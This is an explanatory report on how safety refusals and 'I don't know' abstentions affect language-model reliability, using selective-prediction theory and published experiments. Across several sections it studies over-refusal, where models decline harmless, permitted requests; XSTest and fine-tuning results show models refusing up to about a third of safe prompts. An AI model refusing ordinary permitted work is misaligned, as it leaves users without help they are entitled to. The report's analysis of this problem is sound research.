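# Does safety refusal training make language models more or less reliable?

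## Two reasons for declining, and what counts as reliability

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers who turn these models into assistants want them to decline some requests because answering could cause harm, and others because the model may get the answer wrong. For example, giving someone a local judge's home phone number could put the judge in danger. Telling someone that Christoph Schlingensief directed films and plays harms nobody, but his name is rare enough that a small model may have been trained on little text about him, and it may invent a profession for him if it answers. The assistant could respond to both requests with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

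Withholding the judge's number is a *safety refusal*, which means the assistant declines because answering could cause harm or break a policy. Declining the Schlingensief question is *abstention*, which means the assistant declines because the model does not know the answer or the question has none. An invented profession would be a *hallucination*, a false or invented statement presented as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong, when asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers.

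The requests, like the replies, can look alike. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote matched prompts that differ only in the target, using templates such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" If the target doesn't exist, the right response is to say that no such number can be found. If the target is real but the number is private, the right response is a safety refusal.

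The wording of a reply also doesn't reliably show the reason behind it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of the phrases that make up refusals, lists "I can't help with that" and "As an AI language model" among the typical cues, along with apologies and hedges. A reply that declines for either reason could open with any of these. Researchers often count refusals by searching for such phrases. In one experiment, Son and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains, for instance, "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "unfortunately", which puts both kinds of reply in the same count.

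### Where refusals enter training

Developers train a model in two broad phases. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. As OpenAI points out, this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The objective rewards likely continuations, and a false or harmful sentence can be a very likely one. After pretraining alone, a model tends to continue a question the way similar questions continue in its data.

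*Post-training* is everything after pretraining, and it turns the text predictor into an assistant. Most companies keep their training methods private, but the Allen Institute for AI published its own in full in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Pretraining took about 47 days, including two shorter follow-up stages on selected data and long documents, and post-training took about nine more. This last phase had three steps, which are now common elsewhere.

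The first step is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to make those answers more likely. They teach safety refusals by pairing harmful prompts with polite refusals, and can teach abstention by pairing obscure questions with "I don't know".

The next step is *preference optimisation*, here using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each prompt now has two answers, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the previous step. A refusal can be the better answer to a harmful prompt and the worse answer to a harmless one.

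*Reinforcement learning* comes last. The model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score usually comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a check, such as whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. How this stage affects the model's tendency to say "I don't know" depends on the scoring rule. If a correct answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer.

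Ettinger and colleagues classed about 5% of the supervised fine-tuning prompts for the chat version of Olmo 3 as safety prompts (about 110,000 of 2.15 million). In preference optimisation, the share was about 10% (27,000 of 260,000). They describe the reinforcement learning mixture as general chat, mathematics and code, so the explicit safety training is mainly in the two earlier stages.

Abstention is harder to find in the same inventory because it has no heading. In some of the roughly 200,000 simulated tool-use conversations, the assistant declines because it lacks the information or the tool it needs. CoCoNot, one of the three datasets under "safety", also covers more than harm. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues, lists it as a general collection of requests that a model should decline. A developer who adds "safety data" may therefore be teaching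 some abstention as well.

Much of this teaching also comes from other models. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post from the team behind the model, explains that its recipes use the outputs of other leading models, a practice known as distillation. In many of the preference pairs, the answer marked as better is whichever came from a large model, and the other came from a very small one. Where the larger model refuses too much, the new model may well learn to do the same.

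von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, who sorted thousands of refusals from public training sets, likewise hold that models learn to refuse in post-training. Their title draws nearly the line between abstention and safety refusal, though "cannot" takes in more than missing knowledge: an assistant that handles only text cannot play a song. Pretraining is not irrelevant either. *Know Your Limits* found no research on declining at that stage, but *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) has since tried it, giving otherwise identical models different text, including safety text, in the last stretch of pretraining and then putting them through the same SFT and DPO. Its argument is that the final stretch shapes what later training does.

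### Why one word has covered both

Outside this careful usage, "abstention" and "refusal" are close to interchangeable. Wen and colleagues define abstention as any refusal to answer a query, and they sort the reasons for it under three headings:

- *The query.* The question is ambiguous, incomplete or beyond anyone's knowledge, like the question of what the fastest form of transport will be in 2050.
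- *The model.* The question has an answer, but this model probably does not have it. Schlingensief's occupation is one of their examples.
- *Human values.* Answering could compromise safety, privacy, fairness or some other value.

In this report's terms, the reasons for abstention come from the query and the model, and the reasons for safety refusal come from human values. The fit is imperfect because Wen and colleagues also place "Can you promise to keep my secrets?" under human values. They do so because the question treats the model as a person, but declining to promise has little to do with harm.

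They then turn the three headings into a formula. For a prompt $x$ and a possible response $y$, let $a(x)$ be how answerable the prompt is, $c(x,y)$ the model's confidence in the response, and $h(x,y)$ how well prompt and response accord with human values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The degree of refusal $r$ is

$$
r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if any of } a,\ c,\ h \text{ is } 0\\ 0 & \text{if all of } a,\ c,\ h \text{ are } 1\\ M(a,c,h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
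$$

where $M$ is a rule that the system's designer picks, such as a weighted average or a set of thresholds. An $r$ of 1 means that the system declines outright, and values in between stand for partial answers with hedges or warnings.

This is a sensible design for a product, since any one of the three problems is reason enough to decline. But the result doesn't show which problem led to it, as the opening pair of examples illustrates. If the model has the judge's number, $c$ is high and $h$ is 0, so $r$ is 1. For Schlingensief, $h$ is 1 and $c$ is 0, so $r$ is again 1. The measures built on the framework also combine the two reasons. Wen and colleagues define a model's recall as the share of cases calling for abstention in which it abstains. One minus recall is then the "attack success rate", the standard score for how often people trick a model into harmful answers, but it also counts the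 cases where the model answers without admitting that it doesn't know.

The broad definition has a hypothesis behind it. Wen and colleagues ask whether declining could be a "meta-capability", one general competence that carries over from task to task, and using one word for both behaviours makes that question easier to study. But readers can then mistake evidence about one behaviour for evidence about the other. According to Son and colleagues, the two have mostly been studied separately, abstention in research on uncertainty and hallucination, and safety refusal in research on alignment and on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

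### Four meanings of "reliable"

"Reliable" is as ambiguous as "refusal", and people who disagree about whether safety training makes a model more reliable may be measuring different things. Four of these meanings need separate names.

A model can be reliable in the sense of being *correct over all questions*. This is ordinary benchmark accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions asked. Abstentions and wrong answers both score zero, so guessing can only raise the score. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that admits ignorance has no chance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models under such scoring to students who bluff in an exam.

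Someone who has to act on an answer usually cares more about whether the model is *correct when it answers*, measured as the number of right answers divided by the number of questions answered. The share of questions a model answers is its coverage, and the share of those answers that are wrong is its selective risk. Judged by selective risk alone, a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines everything else gets a perfect score.

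A third sense of reliability is *confidence that matches accuracy*, or *calibration*. If a model attaches 80% confidence to a hundred answers, about eighty of them should be right. Researchers read the confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, or ask it to state a percentage, and then average the gap between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model can still be a poor one. A model that is right a fifth of the time and always reports 20% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

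Finally, a reliable assistant *answers when an answer is possible* and appropriate. It can fail by over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request on safety grounds, or by over-abstention, which is saying "I don't know" to a question it could have answered correctly. The usual measure is the share of suitable questions that the model answers. This measures over-abstention only roughly, because the share also falls when a model declines questions it would have got wrong.

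A single change can raise one of these and lower another. Suppose a model answers 100 harmless, answerable questions and gets 60 right. Its developers then add a rule that it must decline whenever its confidence is below 50%. Under this rule, the model declines 30 of the questions, 10 of which it would have answered correctly.

| Meaning of "reliable" | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
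| Correct over all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Correct when it answers | 60% | 71% |
| Confidence matches accuracy, over all 100 | – | no change |
| Answers when an answer is possible | 100% | 70% |

The model's knowledge and its confidence in each answer have not changed. Whether it has become more reliable depends on which row of the table you use.

Released models show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a test of factual questions on which each response is graded correct, incorrect or "not attempted", and the ideal model gets as many right and as few wrong as it can. OpenAI later reported that its model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong on this test and declined 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate over all questions, but among the questions each model attempted, it was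 right 24% of the time and the newer model 46%. The models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gap comes from abstaining.

### Two questions

Refusing harmful requests and recognising what one doesn't know may be overlapping skills, since developers teach both in the same stages, by the same methods and often in the same words. Practice at refusing might make a model readier to decline whenever an answer would be a mistake. But the two decisions need different information. To refuse a request for the judge's number, a model has to recognise what the request is for and what an answer could do. To abstain on Schlingensief, it has to detect a gap in its own knowledge, which the topic of the question doesn't reveal. A model might therefore do one very well and the other very badly.

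A second question is whether safety and accuracy rise and fall together. Careful training could improve both, but refusal training could also lead a model to withhold correct answers or make the answers it does give worse. This question is separate from whether safety refusal and abstention are related skills. Even if they are unrelated, a model's safety and accuracy could both rise simply because its developers worked on both. Refusal training could also lower accuracy over all questions by making the model decline too often, even if safety refusal and abstention rely on mostly the same mechanisms.

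## When declining to answer makes the remaining answers more accurate

Declining some questions makes a model's remaining answers more accurate exactly when the model would have gotten the declined questions wrong more often than the ones it answers. This condition comes from the theory of *selective prediction*, which deals with systems that may decline to make a prediction and long predates large language models. It applies whatever the reason for declining, so it can be used to test safety refusals as well as abstentions.

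### When an answer is worth the risk

The simplest case is a single question. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and declining costs $d$, somewhere between 0 and 1, because someone else then has to deal with the question. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$. Answering is the cheaper choice when

$$
1-p<d,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad p>1-d.
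$$

This is *Chow's rule*. C. K. Chow wrote about character-recognition machines in a 1957 article, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rejection rule and the general trade-off between errors and rejections. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for declining, the system should answer whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right. If an expert is standing by and the penalty for declining is only 0.05, the threshold rises to 95%. The penalty can also differ from one question to the next, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Declining to name the symptoms of an overdose may carry a far larger penalty than declining a trivia question.

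*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system only has to know which side of the threshold $p$ is on to follow the rule. With a threshold of 80%, the system should give an answer whether it is 88% or 96% likely to be right.

According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people who build real systems usually lack. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For example, suppose a model reports 90% confidence about both capital cities and minor film directors, but is right 99% of the time about the cities and 60% about the directors. With a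 single threshold of 80%, it would answer every question. Raising the threshold above 90% for directors only would prevent most of the errors without affecting the answers about cities.

### Risk and coverage

For a whole set of questions, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the system as a pair of functions. The first, $f$, produces an answer to every question $x$. The second, $g$, determines whether the system gives that answer: $g(x)=1$ means that it does, and $g(x)=0$ means that it responds "don't know" instead. Let $e(x)$ be 1 if $f$'s answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Coverage $c$ and selective risk $R$ are then

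$$
c=E[g],\qquad R=\frac{E[e\,g]}{E[g]},
$$

where $E$ stands for the average over all questions. The product $e\,g$ is 1 only when the answer is wrong and the system gives it anyway.

Most systems attach a confidence score to each answer and give the answer only if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises coverage, and usually raises risk too. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). At full coverage, selective risk equals the system's ordinary error rate. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) describes the usual one-number summary of the curve, the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC). A smaller area means a lower average error rate across coverage levels.

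Geifman and El-Yaniv measured such a curve for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes with an error rate of about 6.5%. They used the network's highest output value as the confidence score. They used half of the test images to choose thresholds, each meant to keep selective risk below a set limit, and checked the thresholds on the other half.

| Limit on selective risk | Selective risk on the other half | Coverage |
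|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 96% |
| 3% | 2.6% | 90% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 85% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 79% |

By declining about a fifth of the images, the system cut its error rate to roughly a seventh of what it had been. Geifman and El-Yaniv explain that the scores only had to rank the answers well, with the likelier errors at the bottom, and did not have to be accurate probabilities. A poorly calibrated model can therefore still be good at selective prediction, as long as its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

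### Which questions a refusal has to fall on

The definition of selective risk leads in two steps to a formula for the effect of refusals. Write $r_0=E[e]$ for the error rate the model would have if it answered everything. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

$$
\mathrm{Cov}(e,g)=E[e\,g]-r_0\,c.
$$

Solving for $E[e\,g]$ and dividing by coverage gives

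$$
R=\frac{r_0\,c+\mathrm{Cov}(e,g)}{c}=r_0+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e,g)}{c}.
$$

Selective risk is lower than $r_0$ only when the covariance is negative, which happens when the model tends to answer the questions it would get right and decline those it would get wrong. If refusals are unrelated to errors, the covariance is zero and the remaining answers are as accurate as before, however many questions the model declines. If the model is more likely to decline questions it would get right than those it would get wrong, the remaining answers become less accurate.

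An equivalent form is easier to use with real data. Let $q$ be the error rate the model would have had on the questions it declined. Then

$$
R=r_0+\frac{1-c}{c}\,(r_0-q).
$$

So refusals lower selective risk exactly when $q$ is greater than $r_0$.

Suppose a model would get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all, but it declines 100. The table shows what happens if it would have got 10, 30 or 60 of those 100 wrong.

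| Refusals | Selective risk | Right answers, share of all questions | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| 100, of which 10 would have been wrong | 32.2% | 61% | 29% |
| 100, of which 30 would have been wrong | 30% | 63% | 27% |
| 100, of which 60 would have been wrong | 26.7% | 66% | 24% |

In the last row, for example, the model gives 900 answers, and 240 of them are wrong. The covariance is $0.24-0.3\times0.9=-0.03$. Dividing by the coverage of 0.9 gives a drop of 3.3 percentage points in the error rate.

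Refusing can make the remaining answers more accurate even if the model would have answered most of the refused questions correctly. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiment, the strictest threshold made the system decline about 21 of every 100 images. Their figures imply that it would have got about 6 of those wrong and 15 right. Declining them still greatly improved accuracy on the rest, because the error rate among the declined images was about 27%, compared with 6.5% overall. But most of the refusals were over-abstentions, so users lost about 15 correct answers for every 100 images.

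How often a model declines is therefore a poor guide to whether its refusals help. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger system. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. After supervised fine-tuning on explanations from a larger model, a model with 4 billion parameters chose to attempt 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right.

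These figures imply that the model could not solve about 13% of the problems it attempted, compared with 18% of all problems, so the covariance had the right sign. But they also imply that the model could have solved nearly six in ten of the problems it declined. A version that Yang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning decided correctly whether to attempt a problem 87.8% of the time.

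The formula assumes that the model's answers stay fixed. Training that changes when a model declines may also change what it answers, which would change $r_0$. A fall in selective risk can therefore come from the model answering better, from it distinguishing right answers from wrong ones better, or from both. Using the formula also requires knowing how the model would have answered the questions it declined. If the model only gives a refusal, researchers have to get those answers another way, such as by instructing it to guess.

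### Why safety refusals rank prompts differently

Abstention depends on how likely an answer is to be right, and safety refusal on what the answer would do. The following formula, which is this report's own illustration and not a result from the literature, puts the two considerations side by side. Let a correct answer bring a benefit $b$ and a wrong answer cost $w$. A correct answer may also do harm $h$, to the user or to someone else. If declining is worth 0, answering is worth

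$$
V=p\,(b-h)-(1-p)\,w.
$$

For a harmless question, $h$ is 0, and answering is worthwhile when $p>w/(b+w)$. This is Chow's rule again, where the penalty for declining, $d=b/(b+w)$, comes from the benefit that the user misses. If a correct answer does some harm but more good, the threshold rises to $w/(b-h+w)$. If $b$ and $w$ are both 10, for example, a model should answer a harmless question when its confidence is above 50%, and a question with $h=5$ when its confidence is above 67%.

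Once $h$ exceeds $b$, the model should decline however sure it is, because even at $p=1$ answering is worth $b-h$, which is negative. If $h$ is greater than $b+w$, answering is worth less the more confident the model is. Suppose that giving out the judge's home phone number has a benefit of 1 and a harm of 20, and that giving a wrong number has a harm of 1. Answering is then worth −2.8 if the model is 10% likely to have the right number, and −18.1 if it is 95% likely.

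Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. That order makes sense for the factual questions they study, but for the judge's number, declining to answer is better than even a correct answer.

Safety refusals can raise or lower selective risk, which is the error rate on the questions a model answers. If the harmful prompts in a test ask for widely published facts, refusing them raises selective risk, because the model would have got most of them right. Refusing prompts that ask for specialised laboratory details lowers it when the model would have got those details wrong. Neither result is evidence about whether the model can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

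On a test that contains only harmless questions, a model whose safety refusals were perfectly accurate would refuse nothing. Its coverage would be 100% and the covariance zero, so safety refusals would not change its reliability. Only over-refusals can change the result on such a test. They lower selective risk if they fall on questions the model would get wrong more often than average, but the formula gives no reason to expect this, since apparent harm triggers them.

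### Comparing models at the same coverage

The example with 1,000 questions also shows how ordinary scores can be misleading. Wrong answers as a share of all questions, which people often report as the hallucination rate, fall in every row where the model declines something, even when 90 of the 100 refusals remove right answers and the remaining answers become less reliable. Accuracy over all questions also falls in all of those rows, including the one where the refusals make the remaining answers more reliable.

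Selective risk avoids both problems, but comparing two models on it is still unfair if one answers far fewer questions, since it may be answering only the easier ones. *Matched coverage* addresses this by comparing the models' selective risk when both answer the same share of questions. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* describes two standard formulations of selective classification. Matched coverage corresponds to the one in which the designer sets a minimum coverage and looks for the lowest risk. In the other, the designer sets a maximum risk and looks for the highest coverage.

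Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores for the same classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, meaning that the system answered for 60% of the images, the error rate on those answers was 10% with one score and more than 20% with the other. The classifier's answers were the same, so the difference came from which 40% of the images the system declined. One level of coverage may not be enough to compare methods, though. *SelectiveNet* (2019), which presents a network trained together with its option to decline, compares methods at six levels from 70% to 95%. In one of its experiments, the new network was clearly better at every level except 95%, where the methods were statistically indistinguishable.

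Language models can be compared in the same way. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) measured AURC and the error rates at 80% and 50% coverage on multiple-choice questions. One confidence score came from the probability the model gave to its chosen answer, and the other came from asking the same model whether that answer was correct. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a test of difficult reasoning, using the second score instead of the first lowered AURC from 0.364 to 0.143 without changing any answers.

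The same method can also make the remaining answers less accurate. On questions about common misconceptions, a small model called TinyLlama tended to be more confident in its wrong answers. A randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 36% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A system that declined the lowest-scoring answers would therefore tend to discard the right ones, and the covariance would be positive. These would be abstentions, not safety refusals, so declining out of apparent uncertainty doesn't guarantee reliability either.

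Kalai and colleagues (2026) show how much coverage can matter when comparing released models. They ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini twice on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. In the first run, they gave no instructions about guessing. In the second, they told the models to guess if unsure, because only correct answers earn credit.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
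| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 57% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 80% |

The last column follows from the others. In the first run, GPT-5-mini's answers are 22 percentage points more reliable. When both models answer nearly everything, the gap shrinks to less than 2 points. So GPT-5-mini's advantage comes almost entirely from declining to answer rather than from knowing more.

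The second run also gives an estimate of how GPT-5-mini would have done on the questions it declined in the first. It answered an additional 62% or so of the test, but the share of right answers rose by only about 6 points. If its other answers stayed the same, it would have been wrong on roughly nine in ten of the questions it had declined. That is well above its overall error rate of 78%, so its refusals helped. The comparison doesn't show whether o4-mini could have done as well if it had declined just as often. Testing that would require ranking o4-mini's answers by confidence and dropping the bottom 63%.

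Matching overall coverage can still hide differences between topics. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, studied thresholds meant to keep the average error rate below a limit. When the mix of question groups shifted, a single threshold broke the limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for groups of questions worked better, but on a harder test they could lead a model to decline every question.

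Safety refusals are likely to cluster in areas such as medicine and chemistry. Two models could each answer 90% of a test, with one declining hard questions from every subject and the other declining most of the medical questions. A fair comparison of their accuracy would need to match the share of questions they answer within medicine as well as overall.

### How grading rewards guessing

Whether a model learns to decline also depends on what its developers measure. Kalai and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that most tests of language models reward guessing, since right-or-wrong grading gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever there is any chance of being right.

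Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade each response on a ten-point scale. Its rubric can give partial credit for "I don't know", but possibly less than for a fair answer with factual errors.

Their remedy is an old one from human exams, some of which take away points for wrong answers. Choose a confidence threshold $t$, and let an error cost $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score of an answer is then

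$$
p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.
$$

Declining still scores 0, so answering is worthwhile when this expression is positive. Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)\,t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.)

This is Chow's rule in another form. Kalai and colleagues note in the later paper that the penalty is equivalent to giving 1 point for a correct answer, $t$ points for declining and 0 for an error. Compared with a correct answer, an error loses 1 point and declining loses $1-t$. Putting $d=1-t$ into Chow's rule gives the same threshold, $p>t$.

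Kalai and colleagues add to Chow's work by proposing that the question itself state the penalty for errors. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better when the penalty is high and a bold one scores better when it is low, so no single model is best at every penalty unless it is always correct. If the prompt states the penalty, the same model can do well throughout by guessing when errors carry no penalty and declining when the penalty is high.

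The 2026 version, published in *Nature*, tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations on four leading models of the time, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice and declines if its two answers disagree. Without stated penalties, this lowered accuracy over all questions for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would reject the method. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell much further, from about 44% of the questions to 14%, and its selective risk from 47% to 25%. About four in five of the extra refusals replaced wrong answers.

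When the prompt included the scoring rule, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero. At zero, where declining earns nothing, it picked the better of the two answers. The models declined more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so always responding "I don't know" would have scored higher.

The argument about scores is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. The claim that these scores cause hallucinations in released models is less certain. It assumes, reasonably, that developers choose data and training methods to raise headline scores, but Kalai and colleagues support it with a survey of benchmarks and did not observe how developers make those choices. At least one developer has released a model, GPT-5-mini, that gives up some accuracy in exchange for far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues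 also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in practice. Sorting every response as correct, wrong or "I don't know" also leaves out hedged answers and treats small and large errors alike.

Penalizing wrong answers can also reward unnecessary safety refusals, because a grader that scores every non-answer as 0 treats an over-refusal the same as an abstention. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the model that would get 300 of 1,000 questions wrong scores 700 − 900 = −200 if it answers everything. If it refuses 100 questions at random, it scores 630 − 810 = −180. Its score rises even though its remaining answers are no more reliable, because its 70% accuracy is below the 75% at which answering an average question is better than declining it. At a penalty of 9, the model could refuse 100 questions of which it would have got 90 right, and its score would not change. A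 model that refuses harmless questions because they sound dangerous can therefore appear better at abstaining when uncertain, and only its selective risk at matched coverage would show that it isn't.

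## How refusal training works and what it teaches a model to react to

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that would be harmful to answer. The training examples don't show which questions the model would get wrong, so if its refusals lower selective risk (the error rate on the questions it answers), they do so by accident. What the model learns to react to depends on details of the examples, including the wording of the refusals.

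### From harmful prompts to refusals

For supervised fine-tuning, developers write the refusals themselves or have another model write them. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, applied this step to five Arabic-capable models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They translated harmful prompts from a public English collection, then tested the models on 12,077 human-written Arabic prompts, about a tenth of them harmful.

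When the training data contained only refusals, three of the five models refused more than 80% of the harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two did by the thirtieth. Adding harmless prompts with helpful answers made the models selective again. Zbib and colleagues tried several proportions for each model, and for four of the five they settled on 19 helpful answers for every refusal. The versions they chose refused 90–93% of harmful prompts, but also 14–23% of harmless ones. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, refusals rose from 70% to 92% of harmful prompts and from 8% to 19% of harmless ones.

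Preference training came next. For harmful prompts, the training pairs ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. For harmless prompts, they ranked either one helpful answer above another or a helpful answer above a refusal. After this step, the Qwen model refused slightly fewer prompts of both kinds (just under 90% of harmful prompts and 14% of harmless ones). A Llama model refused more of both, going from 93% to 96% of harmful prompts and from 22% to 31% of harmless ones.

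Developers can also use reinforcement learning. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained o1 and o3, which write out their reasoning before they answer. A model first receives each prompt with the written safety policy and reasons about whether to comply. A second model discards the unsafe answers. OpenAI then fine-tunes on the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the prompt, so the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. Afterwards, reinforcement learning rewards the model for refusing when it should.

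In all of these methods, the label on an example ("refuse" or "answer") depends on the request and the developer's policy, not on whether the model can answer correctly. The same refusal to give out a judge's home phone number can train a model that has learned the number and one that hasn't. The harmless examples work the same way, since the target is a helpful answer whether or not the model has learned the facts in it. Safety data is therefore easier to reuse across models than abstention data, because a question that one model should decline may be one that another can answer.

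Models can also be made to refuse harmless questions. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, did this for topics such as rivers, using methods that included fine-tuning, prompt instructions and changes to the model's internal activations. Most of the methods produced refusal rates above 80% on the chosen topic. The paper calls this abstention, but the models were following a rule about topics, not responding to gaps in their knowledge. The rule didn't fully carry over to subtopics, such as particular rivers, where refusal rates were 19% lower on average.

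### Harmless requests that look harmful

A model trained this way can wrongly refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for this with 250 harmless prompts. Some use a dangerous word in a safe sense, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Others ask for definitions, historical facts or help with video games. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts that closely resemble the safe ones, such as a question about killing a person, to catch models that answer everything.

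The models tested are now old, but they show the range of possible behaviour. Llama 2, with its original safety instructions, fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partly refused another 22%. It fully refused all but one of the unsafe prompts. A Mistral model fully refused under 1% of the harmless prompts and only 24% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 did better overall than either, fully refusing 6% of the harmless prompts and 98% of the unsafe ones.

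Röttger and colleagues attribute the over-refusals to *lexical overfitting*, meaning that the models react to particular words and ignore the context that makes a prompt safe. They suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in harmful prompts during Llama 2's safety training, but they couldn't check because Meta had not published the data.

XSTest counts any direct attempt at an answer as compliance, however inaccurate, so it measures coverage on harmless prompts but not selective risk. For a few prompts, however, such as a request for James Bond's social security number, an acceptable reply is to point out that the question has no answer. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of the privacy questions about fictional characters, often with a stock apology. It gave safety refusals to these questions when it could have abstained by explaining that the information doesn't exist.

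The test also shows that counting refusals by their wording can overstate them. A search for phrases such as "I'm sorry" gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13% on the harmless prompts, while a count by hand gave 8%, including partial refusals. The search wrongly counted, for example, a reply that began by offering sympathy for the death of a hamster.

Later tests are larger or define over-refusal differently. *OR-Bench* (2024) generates its prompts automatically and also counts refusals of borderline prompts as over-refusal, such as when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. *Blind Refusal* (2026) objects that most tests count a refusal as a mistake only when the prompt is plainly safe. It argues that a model may also be wrong to refuse to help someone get around an unjust or absurd rule.

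### Stock refusals and reasons

If over-refusal comes from reacting to surface features, the form of the training responses may matter as well as the choice of prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) separates safety responses into a refusal statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a reason, which explains what is illegal or dangerous about the request.

They fine-tuned four models that had only been pretrained, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, each on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. The prompts were the same in every version, and only the form of the safety responses changed. The table shows the share of harmful prompts from MaliciousInstruct and harmless prompts from XSTest that two of the models answered.

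| Safety responses in training | Llama, harmful | Llama, harmless | Mistral, harmful | Mistral, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 2% | 48% | 1% | 56% |
| Statement, then reason | 2% | 39% | 0% | 49% |
| Reason only | 6% | 71% | 6% | 75% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 5% | 80% | 8% | 83% |

Training on reasons alone, without the refusal statement, raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama answered from 39% to 71%. It also made the models slightly less safe on MaliciousInstruct, where they answered four to six more of the 100 harmful prompts. On four tests that include jailbreaks, training on reasons alone was about as safe as training on both parts.

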